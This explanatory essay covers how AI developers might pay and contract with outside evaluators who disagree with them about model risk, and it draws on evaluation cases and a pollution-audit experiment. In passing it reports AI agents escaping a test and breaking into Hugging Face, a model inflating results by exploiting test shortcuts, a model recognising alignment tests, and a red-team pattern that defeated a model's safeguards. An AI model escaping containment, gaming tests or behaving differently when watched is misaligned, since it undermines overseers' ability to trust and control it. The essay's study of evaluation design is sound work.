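# How AI developers should pay and contract with outside evaluators who disagree with them about risk

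## What an evaluation contract has to achieve when the two sides disagree about risk

Developers, the companies that build advanced AI models, regularly ask outside evaluators to test their models. An evaluator is any person, organisation or AI system outside the developer's own teams that tests a model or judges its risk. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or at making biological weapons, for unintended behaviour, and for weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Their findings may affect whether the developer continues training the model, uses it internally or releases it to the public. Developers and evaluators often disagree about how dangerous a model is, and the terms on which they work together are mostly private. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers that give evaluators access to non-public information usually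 do so through individually negotiated contracts, which the public rarely sees.

Some evaluators are red-teamers, people who test a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a single pattern that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. Evaluation organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce design tests, inspect a developer's records and publish assessments. Most such organisations are small nonprofits, and METR, one of the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. AI systems increasingly do evaluation work too, because there is now more material than people can read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports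 that three researchers who investigated a security incident at OpenAI in 2026 had to hand much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers.

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. The incident is a large part of why the terms of evaluation became pressing that autumn. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with access to its systems and staff, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Executives of six companies then signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, which NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes as voluntary. By mid-November both Anthropic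 and OpenAI had agreements with such evaluators, but nobody had settled how to pay them. CNBC reported that METR took no payment from OpenAI for its part in investigating the July incident, while Anthropic was to pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation work.

### Effort, an honest report and a result that counts

An evaluation contract has to secure effort that is hard to observe. In one set of hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) improved the tested model's performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget, as OpenAI notes. A model may therefore look harmless after a small test but not after a large one. Good tests can also be expensive to prepare. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator said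 that his team would have to buy information about unpublished software vulnerabilities, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

A developer can ask for a record of budgets, attempts and running time, but it cannot as easily check whether the evaluator thought hard about where to look. An evaluator who searched for weeks and found nothing may submit much the same report as one who barely searched. The search is hidden effort, meaning work whose quality the payer cannot observe directly, and economists call the resulting problem moral hazard.

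The contract must also leave the evaluator free to write what it believes. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that after the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, stood by their findings but acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this had shaped their judgement calls in drafting and redacting. Such pressure can affect a report even when no clause in the contract forbids candour.

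Even a thorough and candid report achieves little if it arrives after the decision or if decision-makers can ignore it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on development decisions. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. Timing matters more now that a model can do harm before its release. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Axios that public release is no longer the important barrier, and some evaluators want testing during training for that reason.

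These aims can conflict. A large reward for finding a flaw encourages the evaluator to search harder, but also to overstate weak findings. Banning such rewards removes that temptation but leaves the evaluator with less reason to search.

### A worked example

Suppose a model may contain one serious flaw. The developer puts the probability of the flaw at 2%, and the evaluator at 20%. Each figure is a risk estimate, the probability someone assigns to a stated harm or flaw. Each is also a prior, because neither side has yet seen the evaluation's evidence. A full search costs the evaluator $20,000 of effort and, if the flaw exists, finds it half the time. The developer's policy is to hold back any model with more than a 10% chance of having the flaw. These numbers are invented to illustrate where different contracts succeed and fail.

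These numbers show why hidden effort is a problem. The developer thinks a full search has only a 1% chance of finding the flaw (half of 2%), while the evaluator thinks it has a 10% chance. Whichever side is right, an honest and complete search will probably end with nothing to report, so an empty report is weak evidence of laziness. If the developer pays a fixed fee, which does not depend on what the evaluator finds or reports, an evaluator who skips the search keeps the fee and saves $20,000. The motive to search then has to come from conscience, reputation or an inspection of the work. The alternative is contingent pay, which depends on a finding, a report or a later event.

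Now suppose a first, inexpensive test comes back positive. The result is a signal, meaning evidence that should move a risk estimate. Its strength is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the signal is if the flaw exists than if it does not. If 25% of flawed models and 5% of sound ones would test positive, the likelihood ratio is 25 divided by 5, or 5.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. It is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

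odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The developer's prior odds are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.020. Multiplying by 5 gives about 0.102, a probability of about 9%. The evaluator's prior odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, and multiplying by 5 gives 1.25, a probability of about 56%. Counting cases gives the same answers. Among 1,000 models like this one, the developer expects 20 to be flawed and 980 to be sound. It expects 5 of the flawed models and 49 of the sound ones to test positive, so 5 of the 54 positive results come from flawed models. The evaluator expects 50 positive results from flawed models and 40 from sound ones, so 50 of the 90 come from flawed models.

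Both sides have seen the same result, agreed on what it means and reasoned correctly. They still disagree on what to do, because the developer's 9% is under the release limit and the evaluator's 56% is far above it. The evaluator's odds were about twelve times the developer's before the test and still are, because the signal multiplied both by the same number. A slightly stronger signal, with a likelihood ratio of 5.5, would have put the developer just above the 10% limit too. The two would then have agreed to hold the model back, even though their probabilities would still have been far apart. A contract can therefore aim for evidence strong enough to put both estimates on the same side of the limit, which is a more modest goal than agreement on the probability.

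### Why the estimates differ

A gap between 2% and 20% can come from five sources, and money does something different to each.

The two sides may have different priors, formed from different theories of how AI systems fail or from different past cases. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which put the recent rate of progress at roughly twice the earlier one. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI) that this called for only a minor change in his views, because he had expected it. By his account, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. The developers had been describing such acceleration, so here the evaluator started out less alarmed than they were. Payment can't remove a difference in priors, because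 an evaluator with a perfect incentive to be accurate will still say 20% if it believes 20%. The developer can only pay for more evidence, which may not be strong enough to settle the disagreement.

Disagreement is easier to resolve when it arises because the two sides have different evidence. In its review of Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. METR would probably have rejected the claim on that evidence alone, but accepted it because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states the aim of closing the gap between what evaluators and a company understand about the company's systems. A fee helps to the extent that evaluators lack tests and staff time. Often they lack permission to see the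 relevant evidence, which the developer has to grant separately.

Sometimes both sides have the same evidence and interpret it differently, which in the terms of the example is a dispute over the likelihood ratio. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on tasks graded by how long they take a human, and a first count suggested that the model could handle tasks of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours without those successes. Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly on a test if a high score might lead OpenAI to restrict it. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples Apollo also found clear signs that it had recognised a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Someone who thinks a deceptive model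 would behave well once it noticed the test will put the likelihood ratio of that good behaviour close to 1, and so will hardly change their estimate. Pay can't settle which interpretation is right, but it can fund a further test to distinguish them, if anyone can design one.

The sides may also agree on the risk but disagree about how much is acceptable. If both estimate the risk at 5%, a developer with a limit of 10% will release the model and an evaluator who would tolerate only 1% will object. A similar disagreement arose in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but the two disagreed about Anthropic's own early warning threshold, which METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed. Paying for information cannot settle how much risk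 is tolerable, and a payment that changed the evaluator's answer would be a bribe. The answer depends on who bears the harm and who has the authority to accept the risk.

Lastly, a stated estimate may differ from what its author believes. A developer with a launch date has a reason to say the risk is 2% when it thinks 6%. An evaluator who gains from alarming findings has a reason to say 20%, and one who hopes for the next contract has a reason to say 3%. Changes to payment can do more about this cause of disagreement than about the others, since payment often produces it. Removing contingent pay from the contract only partly solves the problem. Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic of the evaluators' own independence standard, imagines in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* an evaluator who receives a generous job offer from the developer in the middle of an evaluation, and who fears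 that a critical report would lose him both the job and any future invitation. Even if his fee were entirely fixed, the prospect of future work would still act as contingent pay outside the contract.

A disagreement will usually have several of these causes, and the two estimates alone don't show how much each contributes. To learn more, the parties can exchange their evidence and see whether the gap shrinks. They can also each state, before a test runs, what likelihood ratio they would give to a positive result. If both say 5 and their estimates remain far apart afterwards, the gap comes from something other than how they read that test. Shading is harder to detect, because a shaded estimate looks the same as an honest one from someone with an unusual prior.

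### Five views on pay

The most widely endorsed view is that the developer should pay a fixed fee and the contract should protect the evaluator's independence, meaning its freedom from financial, organisational and editorial control by the developer. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an AI Evaluator Forum open letter that more than 100 people had signed when it appeared, rules out any payment or reward that depends on the evaluator's findings. A second view is that safeguards are not enough while the developer controls the money, so funding should come from elsewhere. Anthropic itself said in a company blog post that it favours pooled or government funding in the long term. A third view is that developers should pay for results, with a bounty for each qualifying flaw that an evaluator demonstrates. A fourth is that they should pay for accurate estimates using a scoring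 rule, a formula that rewards a stated probability according to what then happens. A fifth is that developers should choose evaluators partly because the evaluators disagree with them, since someone who thinks a flaw is 20% likely has more reason to search for it than someone who thinks it is 2% likely.

How well any of these works depends partly on how incentives affect an AI evaluator. A bounty can motivate a person, but an AI system does not spend money, so whatever makes it search hard or report candidly must come from its training, its instructions or the people who run it. Adding evaluators helps more under some views than others, and it helps less when they rely on the same evidence. If ten evaluators read one positive test with a likelihood ratio of 5, their combined evidence still has a likelihood ratio of only 5. No form of pay removes a difference in priors or in tolerance for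 risk, so each view needs an account of who decides, and what the public learns, when the developer still says 9% and the evaluator still says 56%.

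## Fixed fees from the developer, with safeguards for independence

A bonus tied to the release decision can reward an evaluator for misreporting the risk, which is the argument for a fixed fee. In the worked example, the developer puts the risk at 9% after the positive test, the evaluator puts it at 56%, and the release limit is 10%. Suppose the developer will act on the evaluator's number and offers a $10,000 bonus if the model is released. An evaluator who believes the risk is 56% has to report less than 10% to earn the bonus, while one who believes it is 9% can earn it by telling the truth. If the bonus is instead for holding the model back, the first evaluator can earn it honestly, but the second has a reason to report 11%.

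Each bonus therefore gives one kind of evaluator a reason to distort its estimate, and the developer cannot tell which kind it has hired. A fee of $50,000, whatever the report concludes, gives neither kind a reason to do so. The developer can set this fee without knowing the evaluator's prior and pay it without waiting to see whether harm occurs. The fee also preserves honest disagreement, which is useful to a developer who wants an outsider's view.

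Such contracts are easy to set up. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* describes an assessment of clinical systems in which the fee does not depend on a favourable result, and the assessors fix their test scenarios and scoring criteria before they look at any output. Fixing the criteria early also makes it harder for the assessors to move the pass mark towards the result they expected. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, asks some companies to cover its costs and does other work for free. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations.

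### The safeguards

A fixed fee removes one reward for a convenient answer, but a developer can offer others. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, has tried to set out what else a contract should cover in its AEF-1 standard. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), the standard deals with the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, and METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters. The open letter of September 2026 condensed similar terms into a list of minimum conditions.

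The first safeguard in the letter is that no developer should own or govern an organisation that evaluates it. An owner can replace the managers or cut the budget after a bad report, whatever the fee terms are. A conflict can also arise when the evaluator or its staff own stock in the developer. If delaying a release would lower the share price by 5%, an evaluator with $400,000 of stock would lose $20,000 by writing the report that causes the delay. The letter does not mention such holdings, but its ban on rewards that depend on findings arguably covers them.

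The signatories also say that an evaluator should not have "other significant commercial business" with the developer, but they give no figure for "significant". Accountants face the same problem with "material", their term for a sum large enough to change the decision of someone relying on the accounts. Share of revenue, the obvious measure, can mislead. One per cent of a large consultancy's income may exceed a nonprofit evaluator's whole budget, and the careers of the executives who manage that client may depend on it. Brundage and colleagues devote an appendix to the risks of letting the audited company pay, and they call for urgent research into other payment models.

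Editorial control means that the evaluator decides what its report says. In describing how it applies AEF-1, SecureBio says it keeps control of the methods, the analysis and the write-up. It shows the developer its report before publication so that the developer can point out confidential business information, but the developer has no authority to remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio withholds something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. Control over methods matters as much as control over wording, because a developer that picks the tests can influence the conclusion without editing the report. SecureBio also keeps some test questions private and compares the model's scores on those with its scores on the rest, which can reveal that the model had already seen the others.

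In practice, developers can have varying degrees of editorial control. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had been able to review and edit METR's summary of its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, and that METR approved the final text. METR could have refused any change, but a reader cannot tell whether it accepted any softer wording because it was more accurate or because refusing would have been awkward. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors while preventing undue influence on the conclusions. This right is narrower than editing and easier to police.

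Disclosure is the cheapest safeguard but also the weakest. SecureBio states in every public report whether it received funding, and Brundage and colleagues would make disclosure of financial relationships mandatory. Readers who learn of a conflict know to be cautious, but not how much to adjust the estimate. If an evaluator with a large side contract reports a 5% risk, its honest estimate might be 5% or 15%. Disclosure is more useful before the contract begins, when the developer can still choose another evaluator.

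Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period when someone moves from a developer to an auditor or from an auditor to a developer. The first stops people from judging work they recently helped to produce. The second makes the job offer in Bak-Coleman's story less tempting, because the evaluator could not take the job straight away. But few people know how to test advanced models, and many of them learned by working at a developer, so a year's gap keeps some of them out of a field that is short of staff. The September letter does not include cooling-off periods among its minimum conditions.

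Protection from retaliation covers what the developer might do after reading the report. The signatories want evaluators to be safe from retaliatory lawsuits if they choose reasonable methods, discover something embarrassing or reach an unflattering conclusion. They also want evaluators to be confident that their funding will continue in those cases. This last demand is the hardest to meet when the developer pays. The developer can promise in the contract not to sue and can commit to several years of fees, but it still decides whether to renew when those years run out.

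### Accenture at Anthropic

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced an arrangement that tests several of these terms. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will red-team Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, with access comparable to an employee's (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work.

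Anthropic's direct payment to Accenture does not by itself breach the letter's conditions, since the signatories object to money that depends on findings, not to developers' money as such. The other business between the two companies is harder to reconcile with the letter. Tom's Guide points out that they already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so a report that Anthropic's models were unsafe could reduce Accenture's sales even if its evaluation fee stayed the same.

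Anthropic presents this commercial experience as a qualification, saying that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI informs its approach to safety and will help it evaluate the models. This argument has some merit, because an evaluator who has watched companies connect a model to their payment systems may think of failures that a laboratory researcher would miss. But the signatories present their condition on other business as a minimum, and their letter makes no exception for useful expertise.

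Anthropic largely agrees with its critics about the funding. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the company announced the payment and its preference for another system at the same time. Anthropic justified paying directly by the "importance and urgency of this work", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Until pooled or government money exists, the company plans to use different funding arrangements with different evaluators, including pilots in which METR and other organisations would use their own funds, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports. Anthropic also says it remains responsible for the safety of its models, so a favourable report from Accenture would not transfer the blame.

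The agreement is not exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that it will work with other evaluators and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. An evaluator with several clients depends less on each one. But the joint business group ties Accenture to Anthropic in particular, and a $1 billion investment in evaluation pays off only if developers as a group keep buying evaluations. Having other evaluators inside Anthropic may protect independence more than Accenture having other clients, since another evaluator could contradict a report that is too lenient.

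Whether the arrangement fails the letter's condition depends on how much the joint group is worth to Accenture and to the people who run the evaluation. It would help outsiders judge this if Accenture also published the group's revenue and guaranteed that nobody's pay at Faculty depends on the group's sales.

### Checking that the evaluator did the work

None of these safeguards deals with hidden effort, so the evaluator in the worked example still saves $20,000 by skipping the search. The developer needs evidence of effort that does not depend on whether the model has a real flaw.

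Planted flaws provide evidence of whether an evaluator searched. Suppose a third party hides five flaws in the version of the model that the evaluator will test, each as hard to find as a real one, and a full search has a 50% chance of finding each. If the chances are independent, an evaluator who searches fully will miss all five only once in 32 attempts on average, while one who doesn't search will always miss them. The contract can withhold part of the fee from anyone who finds none. A deduction of about $20,650 would make skipping the search unprofitable. With only one planted flaw, the deduction would have to be $40,000, and half of the evaluators who searched fully would incur it.

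Planted flaws suit a contract between people who disagree about risk, because an evaluator who thinks the chance of a real flaw is 2% has as much reason to look as one who thinks it is 20%. Both know that there may be planted flaws to find. But if planted flaws look artificial, an evaluator can learn to hunt for those and neglect the real ones. And if the developer plants the flaws, it can choose easy ones to make a friendly evaluator look thorough, or nearly impossible ones to discredit a critic.

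The same idea extends to routine work through tasks with known answers. An evaluator who has to read thousands of records of a model's behaviour can receive some that experts have already classified, without knowing which. Firms that buy human judgements as training data for AI have long used this check. It works only where there is a right answer, and competent people disagree about much of what an evaluator has to judge.

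Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, studied that harder case with annotators, who are paid to say which of two AI answers they prefer. In their model, an annotator either considers a pair carefully or picks at random, and the company cannot see which. The usual check, comparing the annotator's choices with an expert's, performs poorly because a careful annotator may have different preferences from the expert. Liu and colleagues propose repeating questions to see whether annotators agree with their own earlier choices, since someone who picks at random will contradict them about half the time.

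Likewise, a developer that judges an evaluator's diligence by how often the evaluator agrees with its staff will mark down a diligent evaluator who has a different prior about risk. Checking whether the evaluator rates repeated records the same way is fairer but easier to cheat, since an evaluator who rated every record "safe" without reading it would be perfectly consistent. Catching that would require mixing the repeated records with others whose correct answers are known.

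Liu and colleagues also worked out how much checking a company needs before a contract performs almost as well as if the company could see quality directly. They compared two kinds of pay. Under a binary contract the annotator gets one of two amounts, depending on whether measured quality passes a mark. Under a linear contract pay rises in proportion to measured quality. With n checked samples, the company's shortfall from the ideal shrinks as follows:

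binary contract: in proportion to 1/√(I × n × log n)

linear contract: in proportion to 1/(I × n)

Here I, the Fisher information, measures how much one checked sample reveals about quality. Four times as many checks cut the linear contract's shortfall to a quarter, but the binary contract's only to a little under half. No other contract closes the gap at a faster rate than the linear one. These results hold when effort can take any value between none and full. Where the worker chooses among a few fixed levels, such as searching or not searching, earlier research found that the binary contract does best and that its shortfall falls exponentially as checks increase. A simple deduction may therefore be enough to stop an evaluator from skipping the search, while pay in proportion to measured quality suits the aim of getting it to search well. However, annotators produce thousands of small judgements,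 while an evaluation may offer only a few chances to check.

A developer can also pay someone to review the evaluator's work. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, models a payer who first sees a rough, cheap signal of someone's work and can then buy a closer inspection from a third party. In their example, a customer buys computer code from an AI service and cannot see whether the service used a strong model or a weak one. Compiling the code costs almost nothing but reveals little, so the customer can pay more to have a skilled programmer read it and learn more. The customer commits in advance to a rule for when to inspect and to a payment for each result.

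In one of their cases, the cost of inspection uses up the whole gain from careful work. Careful work costs the worker 1 and is worth 2 to the payer, while careless work costs nothing and is worth nothing. The first signal, like an empty report, is the same whether or not the worker was careful, and an inspection that reveals which it was costs 1. To get careful work, the payer must spend 1 on the inspection and 1 on the worker, which leaves nothing. If the payer could trust the worker, careful work would leave a gain of 1 to share.

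Random inspection is cheaper. If the payer inspects one time in ten and pays 10 whenever the inspection reveals careful work, the worker still expects to receive 1, and inspections cost only 0.1 on average. Inspecting one time in a hundred and paying 100 costs even less. The payer can always save more by inspecting less often and raising the payment to match, and Garbuz and colleagues prove that for this reason a best contract need not exist. In the worked example, a developer following this approach would offer a one-in-a-hundred chance of $2 million for a $20,000 search, and a small nonprofit could not keep running on such uncertain payments.

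One remedy they study forbids the payer from paying more after an inspection than it would have paid without one. This allows something close to a fixed fee, which the evaluator receives unless an inspection shows that it skipped the work. Suppose skipping the work saves the evaluator $20,000 and inspections always detect it. With a fee of $100,000, the developer needs to inspect only one evaluation in five, because a 20% chance of losing $100,000 offsets the saving. With a fee of $40,000, it has to inspect half of them.

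The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes what such inspections can involve, although it is discussing outsiders who check a developer's tests, not an evaluator's. In a replication, the inspector runs the same tests again, which can reveal coding errors or results that depend on the exact wording of a question. This takes time and computing power, and even a careful repeat will produce somewhat different results because models do not answer identically each time. A methodology review examines whether the tests measure what they are supposed to measure, but it cannot catch mistakes made while running them.

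The Forum notes that assessors usually replicate results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. This is sensible for checking facts but risky for checking effort, because an evaluator can avoid scrutiny by finding nothing if only alarming reports are replicated. The contract should therefore also require replication of a random sample drawn from all evaluations, including those that found nothing.

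The rule against contingent pay applies to what the evaluator finds about the model. Part of the fee can still depend on how well the evaluator does the work, as it does with planted flaws and second inspections. An evaluator can lose money for missing planted flaws or skipping agreed tests and still be free to call the model safe or dangerous. To keep deductions from depending on the findings, the contract should specify the work before it starts and let someone other than the developer decide on any deduction.

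### The next contract

Suppose an evaluator expects a profit of $500,000 from future work for the same developer, and thinks that a harsh report would lower its chance of getting that work from 90% to 60%. The report then costs it $150,000 in expected profit, more than seven times the cost of the search, even though nothing in the fixed-fee contract penalizes harsh reports. This can happen without any threat from the developer, as long as the evaluator believes that developers prefer to rehire evaluators who gave them less trouble.

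Critics of the evaluators think this already happens. In *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI companies*, an adviser to the advocacy group ControlAI argues that evaluators depend on developers even when no fee is involved, because developers decide whether and when evaluators get access and what they must keep confidential. He reports that insiders told him they could not publicly criticise AI companies without losing access. He adds that METR's chief executive had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that evaluators who share friends and career prospects with developers will tend to share their blind spots.

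The insiders are anonymous, so their claim is hard to check, but METR and Redwood Research have openly acknowledged a similar worry about their Hugging Face report. The criticism also applies to evaluators that charge no fee. METR takes no payment, but developers have given it access to models and the tokens to run them. The Straits Times reports that critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have still questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. An unpaid evaluator may still fear losing access, so a fee adds to a dependence that already exists.

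One commenter on the ControlAI adviser's essay defended the movement of staff. He wrote that financial regulators also hire from the firms they supervise, because few other people understand the business, and that critics should point to particular bad decisions instead of personal connections. But he thought the fear of losing access was a much better criticism. A cooling-off period can help with the movement of staff, but it does almost nothing about that fear.

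Evaluators can answer that they would lose their reputation by being lenient. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* makes this case for the company's own experts, who work under their own names and have spent decades earning public trust. Forum AI has an interest in saying so because it sells expert judgement, but the risk to reputation is a real deterrent. Its strength depends on how likely the public is to find out. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of exposure, the evaluator's reputation must be worth at least $3 million to outweigh the $150,000 it would lose by being harsh. If the chance is 25%, a reputation worth $600,000 is enough.

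A dishonest evaluator is usually unlikely to be exposed without further checks. A model with a hidden flaw may never cause visible harm, and if it does, the evaluator can say that an honest search would have missed the flaw half the time. Second inspections make exposure more likely, as does a published report with enough detail for others to check. Reputation among developers can weaken the incentive to be honest, because an evaluator known to be easy to work with may win more contracts.

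Other terms reduce the $150,000 directly. A developer can commit to several years of work that it cannot cancel because of a finding. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for favourable auditors. They also propose an oversight body for auditors, modelled on the one for accounting firms in the United States, with the power to withdraw accreditation. An evaluator would then have to weigh losing one client against losing the accreditation it needs to serve any client. But as long as the developer does the hiring, it chooses which accredited evaluator to invite next.

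## Funding and appointing evaluators from outside the developer

In the earlier example, a harsh report cost the evaluator $150,000 because it made the developer less likely to hire it again. Taking the hiring decision away from the developer removes that cost. For example, if an outside body fills each contract by lottery among five qualified evaluators, each has a 20% chance of winning the next contract whatever it wrote in its last report, so it loses nothing by being harsh.

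A lottery also keeps a developer from picking evaluators who already agree with it. A developer that does this can get lenient reports without pressuring anyone, which makes the problem less visible.

### How honest evaluators can produce lenient reports

Suppose five evaluators are equally competent and always report what they believe, but start with different priors on whether the flaw exists. All five see the positive test from the worked example, agree that its likelihood ratio is 5, and update correctly.

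| Evaluator's prior | Estimate after the positive test |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 20% | 56% |

With the release limit at 10%, three of the five evaluators would report that the model is too risky to release. But if the developer hires only evaluators whose priors are no higher than its own 2%, it will hear an estimate of either 5% or 9%. Those two estimates average 7%, while all five average 25%.

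A developer may in good faith choose evaluators whose risk estimates are close to its own. If it believes the risk is 2%, an evaluator whose initial estimate is 20% will seem to have poor judgement, and one whose initial estimate is 1% will seem sensible. The developer can learn roughly what each evaluator thinks from their published work. A fixed fee and full editorial control for the evaluator do not correct this bias, because it enters through the selection, before the contract begins.

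The public also learns less from the report. Anyone who knows how the developer chose can predict that the estimate will be under 10% whether the test is positive or negative. If a lottery picks the evaluator, the estimate is above the limit three times in five after a positive test and one time in five after a negative test, so the public can learn something about the test result from the report.

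A developer can also commission several evaluations and use the one it likes best. Bond issuers do something similar, called ratings shopping, when they approach several rating agencies and hire the one that offers the best rating. A developer can benefit from shopping even if the evaluators all have the same prior, as long as chance affects what they find. Suppose each evaluator reads a different random sample of a model's records and has a 30% chance of drawing one that looks clean enough for an estimate under the limit. The developer then has a 66% chance of getting at least one such estimate if it asks three evaluators, and an 83% chance if it asks five.

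Requiring developers to register every evaluation before it starts and publish all the results would expose shopping, but not selection by prior, because the evaluators who would have said 36% or 56% were never hired and so wrote no report. Correcting that requires someone other than the developer to appoint the evaluators.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on outside appointment comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. The plants in the experiment normally hired and paid a private firm to do the audit.

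This system already had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The state regulator recertified audit teams every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants that disclosed a price had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

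Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group continued to hire their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers chose each plant's auditor by lottery and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, which the researchers called back-checks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

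Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of the plants that had hired their own auditors, without warning the auditors. About 56% of the colleges' readings at these plants were within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported about 85% of theirs as legal. The auditors had therefore falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. Such false reports were about 80% less common under the new system.

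Auditors' readings for suspended particles, an air pollutant, suggest how they had been falsifying their reports. Many of the readings were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, low enough for a plant to look compliant but not so low as to look suspicious.

| Share of particle readings just below the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
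| Plants whose auditor came from the lottery | 39% | 14% |

The new system reduced false reporting but did not end it. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more violations at plants assigned to it by lottery than at plants that had hired it, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

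About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

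Duflo and colleagues trace this pattern to the penalties. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where a plant had reason to fear a penalty. Likewise, a developer that faces no consequence for exceeding a risk limit has little reason to respond to a more accurate evaluation.

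### Which part of the package did the work

The researchers introduced the lottery, the central pool and the back-checks together, and had too few plants to test each one separately. Reports became more truthful in the first year, before the accuracy bonuses began, so the three measures together had some effect without them. When the bonuses began, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonuses also helped, assuming nothing else changed for those plants at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that the back-checks helped, because after a surprise check at a plant that had hired its own auditor, the audit firm reported more accurately at plants of that kind.

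Duflo and colleagues argue that the measures depend on one another. If a central pool pays but plants still choose their auditors, plants can keep shopping for a lenient one. If back-checks are the only change, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor get rehired. If nobody checked their work, auditors could accept higher pay without doing better audits. The Gujarat experiment therefore offers little support for pooling evaluators' fees while developers still choose the evaluators.

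The experiment is also better evidence about pressure than about selection. Auditors in Gujarat could have measured and reported the pollution, but many did not because of how they were hired and paid. The five evaluators in the example above, by contrast, all report honestly and still disagree. No experiment of this kind has tested whether a lottery improves decisions when honest evaluators disagree, so the case for using one then rests on the arithmetic.

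A back-check also needs something to measure. A second team can sample emissions from the same chimney, but nobody can measure the probability that a model will one day cause a catastrophe. A second team can still check whether the evaluator ran the agreed tests and whether the evaluator's figures for common failures are right.

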